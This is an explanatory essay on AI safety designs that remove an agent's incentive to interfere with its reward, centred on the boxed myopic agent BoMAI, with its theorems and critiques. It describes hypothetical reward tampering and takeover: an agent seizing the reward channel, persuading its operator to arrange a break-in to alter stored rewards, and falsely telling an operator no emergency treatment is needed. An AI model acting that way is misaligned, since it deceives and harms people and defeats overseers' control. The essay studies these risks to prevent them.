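# Myopic and asymptotically unambitious agents: designs that remove the incentive to interfere with reward

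## Why would a reward-maximizing agent interfere with its reward, and how could a short horizon stop it?

A myopic agent is an AI program that chooses actions to increase its reward over a short period and gives no weight to what comes after. An asymptotically unambitious agent goes through an unending series of trials and, after some point, has no reason to affect the outside world in pursuit of reward. AI safety researchers study both because a program that maximizes reward may do best by taking control of whatever delivers the reward, and a very capable program might do enormous damage in the process. Agents of both kinds still maximize reward, but over a shorter period, and the aim is that nothing they do to the outside world can increase their reward within that period.

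### Reward, episodes and horizons

The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, usually between 0 and 1. For a chess program, the action is a move, the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The agent learns by improving its policy, which is its rule for choosing the next action from the history so far.

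A reward-maximizing agent does not initially know how its actions affect its reward. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to divide two untested treatments among a population of patients to cure the most. Giving a patient the less promising treatment yields information but may leave that patient uncured. The agent therefore has a reason to experiment, including on where its reward comes from.

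An episode is a bounded run of actions and rewards, such as one game of chess, after which the reward total starts again from zero. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards when choosing an action. At step j of an m-step episode, an agent that cares only about the current episode tries to maximize the expected value of r_j + … + r_m, which includes no rewards from later episodes. Authors use "myopic" for horizons of one step, one episode or a stretch of calendar time. The agents in the argument below have a horizon of one episode.

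Long horizons are attractive because many valuable projects require sacrifices before they bring any benefit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the general problem, in which actions that are poor over a short horizon can bring more total reward over a long one. Taking control of a reward channel fits this description, because the agent spends time preparing without reward and then receives a lasting gain.

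### Why control of the reward would pay

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, break the case for reinforcement learning into three steps. The designers construct a signal meant to express their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximize it, and ensure that doing the task brings more reward than the agent could get in any other way. The last step must hold for every course of action open to the agent, including ones that no designer has imagined. A weak agent cannot find the exceptions, but an agent strong enough to overpower the people who administer the reward could set its own reward to the maximum and keep it there, whether or not it did the task. Researchers call this reward hijacking, reward tampering or wireheading; "reward intervention" covers all of them.

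The clearest example of a reward-maximizing agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, including random ones. Short programs start with more weight than long ones, and Bayes' rule moves weight toward the programs that predicted what happened. To choose an action, AIXI calculates each possible plan's average total future reward across the weighted programs, and takes the first action of the best plan. No computer could carry this out. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm, and *From AGI to ASI* still uses it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. Even though it can't be run, AIXI is useful for a safety argument because it maximizes reward by construction, so its behavior can't be blamed on poor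 training or a lack of intelligence.

Suppose that AIXI's reward depends on which key a person presses on a certain computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses describes this arrangement. Because that hypothesis is true, it will probably come to dominate the others, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter argued in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). If some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and hold down the right key, AIXI will find and follow it.

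The conclusion depends on the agent's starting weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, under which the agent begins with a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. An AIXI with that prior could leave an unguarded keyboard alone indefinitely, but it would be useless unless the arbitrary policy happened to be good. The argument therefore applies to reasonably open-minded agents, which are the ones people would want to build.

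Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, extended the argument to advanced agents in general. Reward is a message about the world, and on their account an agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this in The Conversation with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. Every past reward fits two hypotheses equally well: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. A curious agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the hypothesis its designers preferred, and from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees.

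The argument needs six premises, which Cohen restates and defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal, in favor of the goal its designers intended.
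4. An experiment to tell those two hypotheses apart is possible, and costs little according to either of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, where winning is possible at all.

The first four premises explain how an initially ignorant agent comes to want control of its reward, and the last two explain how it could get that control. Some are less secure than others. Cohen concedes that the third fails for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, because "the world is a chess board" is a far simpler hypothesis than one with a planet, a computer and a memory cell in it. But Cohen expects most economically useful agents to model the real world, where this exception doesn't apply. The second premise also has exceptions,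 including Cohen's theoretical design for a "pessimistic" agent. Even so, the essay gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose developers make no effort to break a premise will violate at least one anyway. Cohen describes these odds as biased toward optimism.

Critics have also disputed an earlier step in the argument. They say that agents that learn through reward need not be trying to get it, just as people don't spend their lives trying to maximize dopamine. Cohen answers with a thought experiment in which an agent plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat the score as evidence, test ideas about where the score comes from and act on the best idea, which amounts to deliberately optimizing reward. Cohen argues that an agent with that skill would at least consider using it elsewhere and would discover that it works.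 The thought experiment is convincing about how the agent would learn to play the games, but it can't establish that the agent would use the skill elsewhere, which is a prediction about how a trained system generalizes. This dispute doesn't affect AIXI, whose only goal is to maximize reward.

Cohen and Hutter think that an agent already receiving the maximum reward would still compete with people for energy. Its goal is for the camera to see a 1 at every future moment, and more energy can always slightly reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will interrupt the reward. This is a special case of what Cohen and colleagues, following Steve Omohundro's 2008 work, call the Instrumental Convergence Thesis: an agent with almost any goal is likely to pursue power, since power makes almost any goal easier to reach. Protecting the camera against such risks makes sense only if the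 agent counts rewards far into the future. An agent that counts rewards only through this afternoon has no reason to guard against asteroids.

### Control incentives

Causal influence diagrams let us check for such motives without guessing at an agent's psychology. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for the quantity the agent maximizes, and circles for the other relevant variables. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

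The problem can be shown in a diagram with a square for the agent's action, a diamond for its reward, and two circles between them. One circle is the state of the task, and the other is the state of the reward machinery, meaning the sensor, the keyboard and the person who types. Arrows run from the square to both circles and from both circles to the diamond, so the agent can affect its reward through either one. The designers intended the agent to earn reward through the task, but it can increase its reward just as well through the machinery.

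In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) made this precise for problems with a single decision. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, it could change the expected reward by choosing a decision purely for its effect on X, with every other effect of its behavior held fixed. They proved that such an incentive is possible if and only if the problem's diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to X and on from X to the reward. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the reward, so the agent gains nothing by influencing X.

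One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may earn more by making the user more emotional and hence more predictable. One fix is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences would predict. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, which removes the incentive to cause them.

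Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to the mechanism that sets the reward. In their toy world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid toward a goal area. One tile holds the reward for each rock and another holds the reward for each diamond. Stepping on either tile flips its value between −1 and +1. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, and a visit to the user's tile would correct them. The optimal policy for an ordinary reward maximizer is to set both values to +1 and then deliver both rocks and diamonds.

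We can rule out an incentive if the diagram has no path for it, but a path shows only that the incentive may exist. Both inferences assume that the diagram is causally correct. In the 2019 paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter note that an agent that has to learn how the world works plans with its own world-model, the hypothesis it uses to predict observations and rewards. They warn that the diagram in this model may contain arrows that the real one lacks.

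The diagrams can represent time by using a separate diamond for the reward at each step, with an arrow from the outside world to every reward that outside events could affect. A long-horizon agent maximizes all these rewards. A myopic agent maximizes only those before the end of the episode, so a path that reaches only later rewards gives it no incentive. Whether any path reaches an earlier reward depends on how quickly outside events can affect it. The diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger, so comparing them takes some arithmetic.

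### How short is short enough?

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work. If it instead intervenes in its reward, it gets nothing during k steps of preparation and 1 per step afterward. Over a horizon of m steps, with m at least k, it gets 0.8m from honest work and m − k from intervention. Intervention yields more reward when m − k > 0.8m, that is, when m > 5k.

With k = 30, the break-even point is 150 steps. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps collects 970 by intervening and 800 by working, so it intervenes. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps would collect 70 by intervening and 80 by working, so it works. Both agents may know exactly how to take control, be equally clever, and have identical beliefs about the world, differing only in the length of their horizons.

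The short horizon has done its job here, but only because 30 steps is a long time for an agent that counts 100. Other values of k give other answers:

| Steps of preparation (k) | Break-even horizon (5k) | Intervention over 100 steps (honest work: 80) | Intervention over 1,000 steps (honest work: 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 95 | 995 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 980 |
| 30 | 150 | 70 | 970 |
| 250 | 1,250 | 0 | 750 |

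A short horizon on its own stops only slow tampering. At a horizon of 100 steps, any scheme that takes fewer than 20 steps to prepare earns more reward than honest work. More capable agents tend to need fewer steps to prepare, so a horizon that is safe for today's agent may be too long for its successor.

The break-even horizon also depends on the reward for honest work. If that reward is h per step, the horizon becomes k/(1 − h). An agent needs 20k steps to break even on intervention when h is 0.95, but only 2k when h is 0.5. Designers could therefore gain some safety by making rewards generous. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2019 paper that, in the extreme case, an agent has no motive to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. However, such a function gives the agent no information about the task.

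The risk of failure also lengthens the horizon at which intervention becomes worthwhile. If the attempt succeeds with probability p and yields no reward when it fails, its expected return is p(m − k). At p = 0.9, the break-even horizon rises from 5k to 9k. At p = 0.8 or below, intervention does not beat honest work over any horizon. This offers some protection against a reckless scheme, though a capable agent would presumably look for one with better odds.

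A short horizon also discourages the experiment that the agent would run before interfering with its reward. Cohen's essay names myopia as a direct way to cast doubt on the fourth premise, that the test requires little sacrifice of reward, because the test uses up a larger share of the time that the agent cares about. If holding up the piece of paper takes five steps away from honest work, the agent gives up 4 units of reward. That is 0.5% of what a 1,000-step agent could earn honestly and 5% of what a 100-step agent could. This deterrent is modest, and it weakens if the test takes less time.

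Shortening the horizon until no conceivable scheme fits inside it would also leave the agent unable to do much work. Confinement raises k instead. If a barrier prevents every outside event from changing the agent's reward before the episode ends, any scheme that runs through the outside world has a k of at least m. Such a scheme earns 0 within the episode, compared with 0.8m for honest work, regardless of the episode's length or the agent's capability. In Cohen's terms, this defeats the fifth premise, because the barrier provides a theoretical argument that the achievement is impossible in the time available.

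The barrier would not be enough by itself, because a confined agent with a long horizon could persuade its operator to do something after leaving that would increase the agent's reward in a later episode.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyzed an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. People act on the answers they receive, so an agent restricted to text can still choose that text for its effects next year. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter credit the Oracle proposal as one of their sources and add a time limit in their own design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI maximizes reward within a single episode while sealed in a room with its operator, and the episode ends before the door opens. It can still affect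 the reward machinery inside the room, including the operator.

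## How is the boxed myopic agent built, and does it learn its job?

BoMAI consists of a physical arrangement that limits what the agent's actions can affect and an algorithm that picks those actions. Cohen and colleagues use the arrangement to argue that BoMAI has nothing to gain from the outside world. They use the algorithm to prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a person doing the same job.

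### One episode in the room

An episode begins when an operator enters a room with a single door and starts the program, which locks the door. The computer has no connection to the outside. At each step, BoMAI's action is to print a limited amount of text on a screen. The operator reads it, then types a reply, which is BoMAI's observation, and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator wants a proposal for cancer research, BoMAI might print a draft, receive a question about it and a reward of 0.6, print an answer, and so on until the episode's m steps are over.

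The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens. The computer fills each remaining step with an empty observation and a reward of 0. If the operator of a 100-step episode presses the button after step 60, BoMAI gets no reward for the last 40 steps, and its total reward is final before anyone outside can react to what it wrote. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

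This rule gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room. Cohen presented an early version of the design in a 2019 post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. In response, Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. Even if the right answer is yes, BoMAI will print "no", because "yes" would make the operator leave. Cohen accepted the point and said BoMAI is suited only to tasks that the operator can reward without leaving. Cohen also agreed that the operator could end the episode by entering one reward for all of it, so that BoMAI would have no reason to prolong the visit.

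The operator is needed for tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, such as constructing a good argument, but is not a safety measure. For a simple task, a program could give the rewards instead. One of Cohen's examples is an automated laboratory that reads BoMAI's text as a sequence of amino acids, makes the protein, and bases the reward on how the protein behaves.

### Why the outside world offers no reward

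The informal argument that BoMAI is unambitious has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase the reward for its current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By that time, it has already received all the rewards for the episode.
4. Therefore, no change to the outside world helps it get more reward in the current episode.

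Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave the room and build a machine that would take over the keyboard and type a reward of 1 forever. The machine would increase BoMAI's reward only from the next episode onward, so BoMAI has no reason to prefer the words that would persuade the operator over any others that would earn the same reward in the current episode.

We can trace this on a causal influence diagram. Arrows run from BoMAI's action to the state of the room, which includes the operator, and from there to the current rewards. The room affects the outside world only between episodes, when the operator can come and go, and the outside world then affects the room in the next episode. Every path from an action through the outside world therefore leads to a later episode's reward, so BoMAI has no control incentive on the outside world, though it does have one on the room.

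Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position "properly unambitious", meaning that outside interventions are useless to it. BoMAI must also learn that they are useless, and a diagram of the real world can't guarantee that it will. Cohen and colleagues address this problem with a fifth theorem and a prior that penalizes memory use. Keeping BoMAI ignorant of the outside world would not work, because a sufficiently advanced agent would infer from what happens in the room that an outside world exists.

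### How BoMAI learns and plans

BoMAI's reward total resets each episode, but the agent keeps every action, observation and reward since the first episode and uses them all to make predictions. In episode 500, it can use what an operator told it in episode 3, while giving no weight to the rewards of episode 501. It can therefore learn a great deal about the outside world without gaining any reason to change it.

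Each of BoMAI's world-models gives a probability to every possible observation and reward, based on the history so far and the next action. A world-model ν starts with a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. After each reply, BoMAI applies Bayes' rule:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × (probability ν gave to the reply) ÷ (average probability of the reply across all world-models, by weight)

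At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects the world-model with the greatest weight and plans with it alone. Suppose there are only two world-models, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the second gives the replies in each episode three times the probability that the first does. The weights are equal after one episode, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.75. BoMAI will therefore be using the second world-model by episode 3 at the latest, and its behavior may change abruptly when it switches.

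BoMAI compares policies by calculating how much reward each would bring if the selected world-model were true. At step j, the value of policy π in world-model ν is the expected value of r_j + … + r_m, given the history so far, when π chooses the actions and ν produces the replies. BoMAI follows the policy whose value is highest at the start of the episode. Unlike AIXI, it does not average over its hypotheses or count rewards from later episodes.

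One commenter on the 2019 post asked whether BoMAI, after a bad start to episode 117, might try to get the episode rerun elsewhere with better rewards. Cohen replied that in each of BoMAI's world-models, episode 117 is a stretch of steps that happens only once. Arranging a rerun would also require the operator to leave, which would end the episode. Cohen conceded that one could construct a world-model in which reward came from a randomly chosen copy of the agent, and the prior must exclude such hypotheses.

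### When the mentor takes over

An agent that plans this way has little reason to experiment. It does not value knowledge that would help only in later episodes. Because it plans as if its selected world-model were true, it also sees no benefit in testing that model against the others. It therefore needs a separate rule for exploration.

Letting BoMAI choose its own experiments would be dangerous. In the comments on the 2019 post, Cohen said that the cleverer exploration methods under consideration were unsafe because an agent with "insatiable curiosity" would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a cheat code. BoMAI instead hands entire episodes to a human mentor and asks the mentor at each step what to print. The operator, a different person, replies and gives rewards as usual.

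BoMAI also has a list of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It updates their weights only after the mentor's episodes, because only those contain the mentor's choices. Before episode i, it calculates the expected information gain, IG_i, which measures how much an episode with the mentor would be likely to change its weights. For each possible outcome, it takes the logarithm of (new weight ÷ old weight) for every pair of a world-model and a mentor policy, and averages these using the new weights. It then averages over the outcomes, according to how likely it thinks each one is. The probability that it calls the mentor is

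p_i = min(1, η × IG_i),

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose.

Suppose BoMAI assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, and an episode with the mentor would show which one is true. The expected information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, so with η = 1, BoMAI calls the mentor with a probability of about 69%. If it were already 99% sure of one hypothesis, the probability of a call would be about 5.6%, and at 99.99% it would be about 0.1%.

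### The truth must be on the list

The four theorems about BoMAI's learning depend on what Cohen and colleagues call the Prior Support Assumption. The true environment, μ, must be one of BoMAI's world-models, and the mentor's real policy, π^h, must be one of its hypotheses about the mentor. Both must start with a weight above zero because Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. The theorems also require the prior to have finite entropy, meaning that BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite.

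One way to meet the assumption is to include every computable world-model, as AIXI does, and every computable policy. The assumption then requires only that a computer with a supply of random bits could simulate the world. Wei Dai asked whether quantum physics was a problem, since an ordinary computer may need exponentially more time to simulate it. Cohen answered that the assumption would still hold, because the simulation takes a finite number of steps per episode. But Cohen accepted that the extra time could make the true world-model very slow to become the most probable one under the early design's prior, which penalized long computations.

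The assumption requires far more computation. BoMAI must simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds, so nobody could ever run it as written. A practical version would need a much shorter list of hypotheses, and the truth would almost certainly not be on it. In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, Hutter (2009) dismisses the claim that selecting a single best hypothesis works even when the truth is missing from the list as exaggerated. The truth must at least be close to one of the listed hypotheses. The theorems are therefore evidence about an ideal agent, and a practical approximation would need its own analysis.

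### How often does BoMAI need the mentor?

The sum of the squared exploration probabilities, p_i², over all episodes has a finite expected value (Theorem 1, Limited Exploration). The exploration probability therefore tends to zero with probability 1.

The proof relies on the fact that, over all episodes, BoMAI can't expect to gain more information than it lacked at the start, which is the entropy of its prior, Ent(w). The mentor takes over episode i with probability p_i, so BoMAI expects to gain at least p_i × IG_i from that episode, where IG_i is the information it expects to gain if the mentor takes over. The exploration rule ensures that IG_i is at least p_i/η, so the expected gain is at least p_i²/η. BoMAI therefore expects the sum of p_i² over all episodes to be at most η × Ent(w).

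That figure is an average over all the worlds that BoMAI considers possible, weighted by its prior. The true environment and the true mentor together have a weight of w(μ) × w(π^h) in this average. No world contributes a negative amount, so the true world's contribution can't exceed the total. Dividing by its weight gives the bound that Cohen and colleagues prove for the true world:

E[p_0² + p_1² + p_2² + …] ≤ η × Ent(w) ÷ (w(π^h) × w(μ))

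The bound is finite but extremely weak. With η = 1, an entropy of 200, and weights of 2^−100 each for the true environment and the true mentor, the bound is 200 × 2^200, or about 3 × 10^62. BoMAI could call the mentor in each of its first 3 × 10^62 episodes without violating it. At one episode per second, that would take more than 10^44 times the current age of the universe.

Even these weights are higher than we should expect. If a hypothesis's weight halves with each bit needed to describe it, a weight of 2^−100 corresponds to a 100-bit description, which is less than 13 characters of ordinary computer text. A description of the world or of a person would presumably be much longer, and each additional bit doubles the bound. BoMAI's penalty on memory use can also lower the true environment's weight, which would weaken the bound further.

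The theorem gives only an upper bound on exploration, so BoMAI might need the mentor for a few hundred episodes or for longer than any civilization will last. The bound in this example is just 200 when averaged over worlds drawn from BoMAI's own prior. The other factor, 2^200, comes from requiring the bound to hold in one specific world that BoMAI initially considered very unlikely.

It also doesn't follow that BoMAI ever stops calling the mentor. If p_i were 1/i^0.6, the squares would have a finite sum but the probabilities would not. BoMAI would call the mentor about 630 times in the first million episodes and keep calling forever, though less and less often. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor. The owners could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's work, but they would lose any guarantee of further improvement.

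In the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues say that Theorem 1 "essentially means" that the exploration probability p_i shrinks faster than 1/√i, with probability 1. The 2021 version makes the same remark about the expected value of p_i. Neither statement follows from the theorem, because p_i could spike occasionally. Suppose that p_i is 1/k in episode 4^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and zero in every other episode. The squares have a finite sum, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64. But in episode 4^10, p_i is 1/10 while 1/√i is only 1/1,024. Later spikes exceed 1/√i by even larger factors.

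The remark would be correct if the exploration probability never rose, but BoMAI's can rise, because a surprising reply may restore weight to a hypothesis that had almost none. Cohen and colleagues call the decay non-uniform in the 2021 version. By Olivier's theorem, which *The ideal test for the divergence of a series* (2023) generalizes, if positive terms never increase and have a finite sum, then n times the nth term tends to zero. If the probability never rose, applying this to p_i² would give exactly the rate that Cohen and colleagues mention.

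Without Olivier's condition, a weaker result holds, which *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series* (2012) attributes to Šalát and Toma. The product still tends to zero if we leave out a set of terms with zero density, meaning a set whose share of the first N terms tends to zero as N grows. Exploration therefore falls faster than 1/√i, apart from increasingly rare exceptions. The error doesn't affect the other theorems, which need only that the exploration probability tends to zero.

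### Do its predictions and rewards catch up?

By Theorem 2, BoMAI learns to predict episodes that the mentor controls. Its selected world-model assigns a probability to every possible course of such an episode. With probability 1, the largest difference between these probabilities and the true ones tends to zero as the number of episodes grows.

To see why, suppose the two probabilities differ by at least ε for some course of events. BoMAI must then assign this course a non-negligible probability, and the weights would shift noticeably if it happened. BoMAI therefore expects to learn something from the mentor, which keeps the exploration probability above a certain level. But Theorem 1 ensures that the exploration probability eventually falls below any fixed level and stays there, so errors this large must eventually stop.

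That level depends on z, the lowest weight that BoMAI ever gives to the true combination of environment and mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that z is above zero with probability 1, and that an error of ε keeps the expected information gain at or above

½ × z³ × ε × (1 − √(1 − ε))².

With η = 1 and z = 0.5, an exploration probability below about 0.000016 would rule out an error of 10 percentage points. With z = 0.01, the probability would have to fall to about 1 in 8 billion. BoMAI can't calculate z, because that would require knowing which hypothesis is true, so the operators can't use a low exploration probability to confirm that its predictions are accurate.

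Theorem 3 is the same result for episodes in which BoMAI follows its own plan. The proof relies on Hutter's 2009 theorem that if the truth is on a countable list of hypotheses, the predictions of the most probable hypothesis converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds even if the world is unstable or mistakes can't be undone. Hutter's examples include climates that an asteroid could change irreversibly and drivers who can't undo one second of inattention.

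BoMAI need not identify the true world-model, and may switch between world-models forever, as long as their predictions become indistinguishable from the truth. To apply Hutter's theorem, Cohen and colleagues imagine an outside observer who uses BoMAI's world-models and weights to predict the whole record of actions, observations and rewards. By the theorem, the observer's predictions converge to the truth. Since the mentor eventually controls only a small share of episodes, BoMAI's predictions about its own plans must converge too.

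BoMAI may make many more wrong predictions because it relies on one world-model at a time. Hutter illustrates this with hypotheses that each predict one definite sequence. If the true hypothesis is number 1,000,000 on the list, an agent that always uses the first hypothesis not yet refuted can make up to 999,999 wrong predictions. An agent that takes a vote, weighting hypothesis n in proportion to 1/n², makes at most about 40.

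The same gap appears when the hypotheses give probabilities. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter found that their bound on convergence speed was exponentially worse for a single best hypothesis than for a weighted average. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−100, the bounds in Hutter's 2009 paper limit the total expected error of one-step predictions to about 69 for the average and about 3 × 10^31 for the single best hypothesis.

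Planning with only the top-ranked world-model does have a safety advantage, which Cohen summarized in the comments on the 2019 post as "if you're not first, you're last". A dangerous hypothesis in second place has no influence on BoMAI's plan, whereas several dangerous hypotheses in a weighted average could jointly affect it.

These bounds limit how many mistakes an agent makes, but not when it makes them. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list is "always 1" and the truth is "1 for the first n steps, then 0 forever". The agent predicts correctly for n steps and then makes its only mistake. We can make n as large as we like, and the correct predictions give no sign that a mistake is coming.

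Theorem 4 uses the accuracy of BoMAI's predictions to show that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least as high as the mentor's would be in its place. More precisely, for any ε > 0, BoMAI's expected reward falls more than ε short of the mentor's in only finitely many episodes, with probability 1.

Suppose that in some 100-step episode the mentor would earn 70 on average, while BoMAI's plan would earn 60. BoMAI chose its plan because its selected world-model predicted that no other policy, including the mentor's, would earn more. The model's prediction must therefore be at least 5 too high for the plan, at least 5 too low for the mentor, or both. Theorems 2 and 3 ensure that errors this large happen only finitely many times. BoMAI still calls the mentor occasionally, but those episodes earn the mentor's reward and become rarer.

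Theorem 4 would be trivial on its own, since a program that called the mentor in every episode would match the mentor perfectly. It matters because, combined with Theorem 1, it ensures that BoMAI eventually achieves the mentor's level of reward while doing almost all the work itself. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because the proof doesn't depend on the task. However, if the mentor is bad at a task, BoMAI can satisfy the theorem by being equally bad at it.

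### Could it far surpass the mentor?

Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI's reward will be "vastly superhuman". They argue that no one comes close to learning all they could from the observations people routinely make. If the operators supplied enough relevant data, BoMAI would learn a world-model that accurately predicted the effects of cancer treatments. It could then propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about cancer.

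The theorems don't establish this, because they cover only what the mentor does and what BoMAI does. Suppose the most probable world-model wrongly predicts zero reward for a kind of proposal that the mentor never makes. BoMAI would never make one either, so it would never receive the evidence that could correct the error. It might stay at the mentor's level forever, even if its predictions about everything it actually did were perfect. A commenter on the 2019 post described a more extreme case, a world-model that is accurate about anything the mentor might do but assigns arbitrary rewards to most other actions.

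Still, there is some reason to believe the conjecture. A world-model that predicts thousands of varied replies about cancer probably has to represent some biology, and that biology would also apply to treatments nobody had proposed. BoMAI would also search through every possible plan, which no mentor can do. BoMAI would probably do better than its mentor on many tasks. How much better depends on how well its world-model predicts the results of untried actions, which none of the four theorems addresses.

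AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether BoMAI would be impressive for the amount of computation it uses. Its planner evaluates the world-model about 2^(episode length) times, which is more than 10^30 evaluations for an episode with 100 yes-or-no choices. Christiano bet that 10^30 people working together would be at least as smart, since they could carry out the same brute-force search and would probably find a better method. He also asked why anyone with such a good model of physics wouldn't just simulate a person thinking for a long time.

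Cohen replied that BoMAI would not need a perfect simulation to be useful, because people manage with very rough models of one another. Cohen expected BoMAI to far surpass human performance while its models were still rough. A practical version could also replace the exhaustive search with a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which examines only a sample of possible plans. In the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, an exhaustive method for choosing moves in a game. Minimax is impractical for chess or Go, but it came before programs such as AlphaZero.

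This reply makes a practical successor conceivable, but it doesn't show that the successor would keep BoMAI's guarantees. Cohen acknowledged that any approximation might make the agent unsafe and would need checking. Cohen thought the most plausible danger was that it would create a new opening for "optimization daemons", processes that arise inside a learning system and pursue their own goals.

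## What does the unambitiousness theorem prove?

Theorems 1 to 4 show that BoMAI eventually predicts its rewards accurately and earns at least as much as its mentor, but they don't show that BoMAI comes to believe the outside world can't affect those rewards. The informal argument for that belief was that every reward is final before the door opens. But the computer stores the rewards in its memory, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate", and someone could alter the memory after the operator leaves. Their fifth theorem is meant to show that BoMAI will probably stop planning around that possibility.

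### The altered-memory hypothesis

In the 2019 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues compare two world-models. The intended hypothesis simulates the world's response to BoMAI's action until the operator types a reward and outputs that reward. The altered-memory hypothesis keeps simulating for another year and outputs whatever the computer's memory then holds as the reward for that step. If nobody alters the memory, both models output the same reward.

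The two hypotheses can still lead BoMAI to choose very different plans. Suppose an episode consists of one message and one reward, and an honest message earns 0.8. BoMAI could instead write a message that persuades the operator to arrange a break-in after leaving. The operator would type only 0.7 for this message, but there is a 90% chance that the intruder would later change the stored reward to 1. Under the intended hypothesis, the persuasive message is worth 0.7, so BoMAI prefers the honest one. Under the altered-memory hypothesis, the persuasive message is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, so BoMAI sends it.

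Honest episodes provide no evidence about which hypothesis is right, because both give the same probability to every reward the operator types. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor. If the altered-memory hypothesis starts with twice the weight of the intended one, it still has twice the weight after a million honest episodes. The mentor's episodes don't help either, unless the mentor tries to have the memory altered. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed BoMAI's starting weights to favor the intended hypothesis.

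### A machine with limited memory during episodes

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has a fixed list of internal states and reads and writes symbols on tapes. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues give every machine five tapes. The machine reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. The last two tapes are working memory, one with a fixed length of ℓ cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and one with unlimited length.

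The machine alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it can read actions and write replies, but it can't move along the unlimited tape. Apart from its internal states, its working memory is essentially the ℓ cells of the bounded tape.
- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape freely, but it can't write any observations or rewards.

Each world-model makes its predictions during an episode using a limited amount of memory, and can access its unlimited memory only between episodes.

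The intended hypothesis fits this arrangement well. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape to simulate the outside world up to the moment when the operator enters the room. During the episode, it needs to simulate only the room, because BoMAI's actions can't affect anything outside. The outside world stays frozen on the unlimited tape until the operator leaves, and then the simulation catches up. An agent that plans with this hypothesis predicts no benefit from influencing the outside world, because in the simulation nothing outside the room changes until the episode's rewards are complete.

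The altered-memory hypothesis requires more computation during the episode. Before it can output a reward, it must calculate how the latest message will affect a year of outside events. Calculating this after the episode would be too late, because the hypothesis can't write rewards then. Calculating it in advance, before BoMAI's actions are available, would require an answer for every possible sequence of actions. Even 100 yes-or-no choices allow 2^100 sequences, and the answers would have to fit on the bounded tape. Intuitively, then, the altered-memory hypothesis needs a longer bounded tape than the intended hypothesis does.

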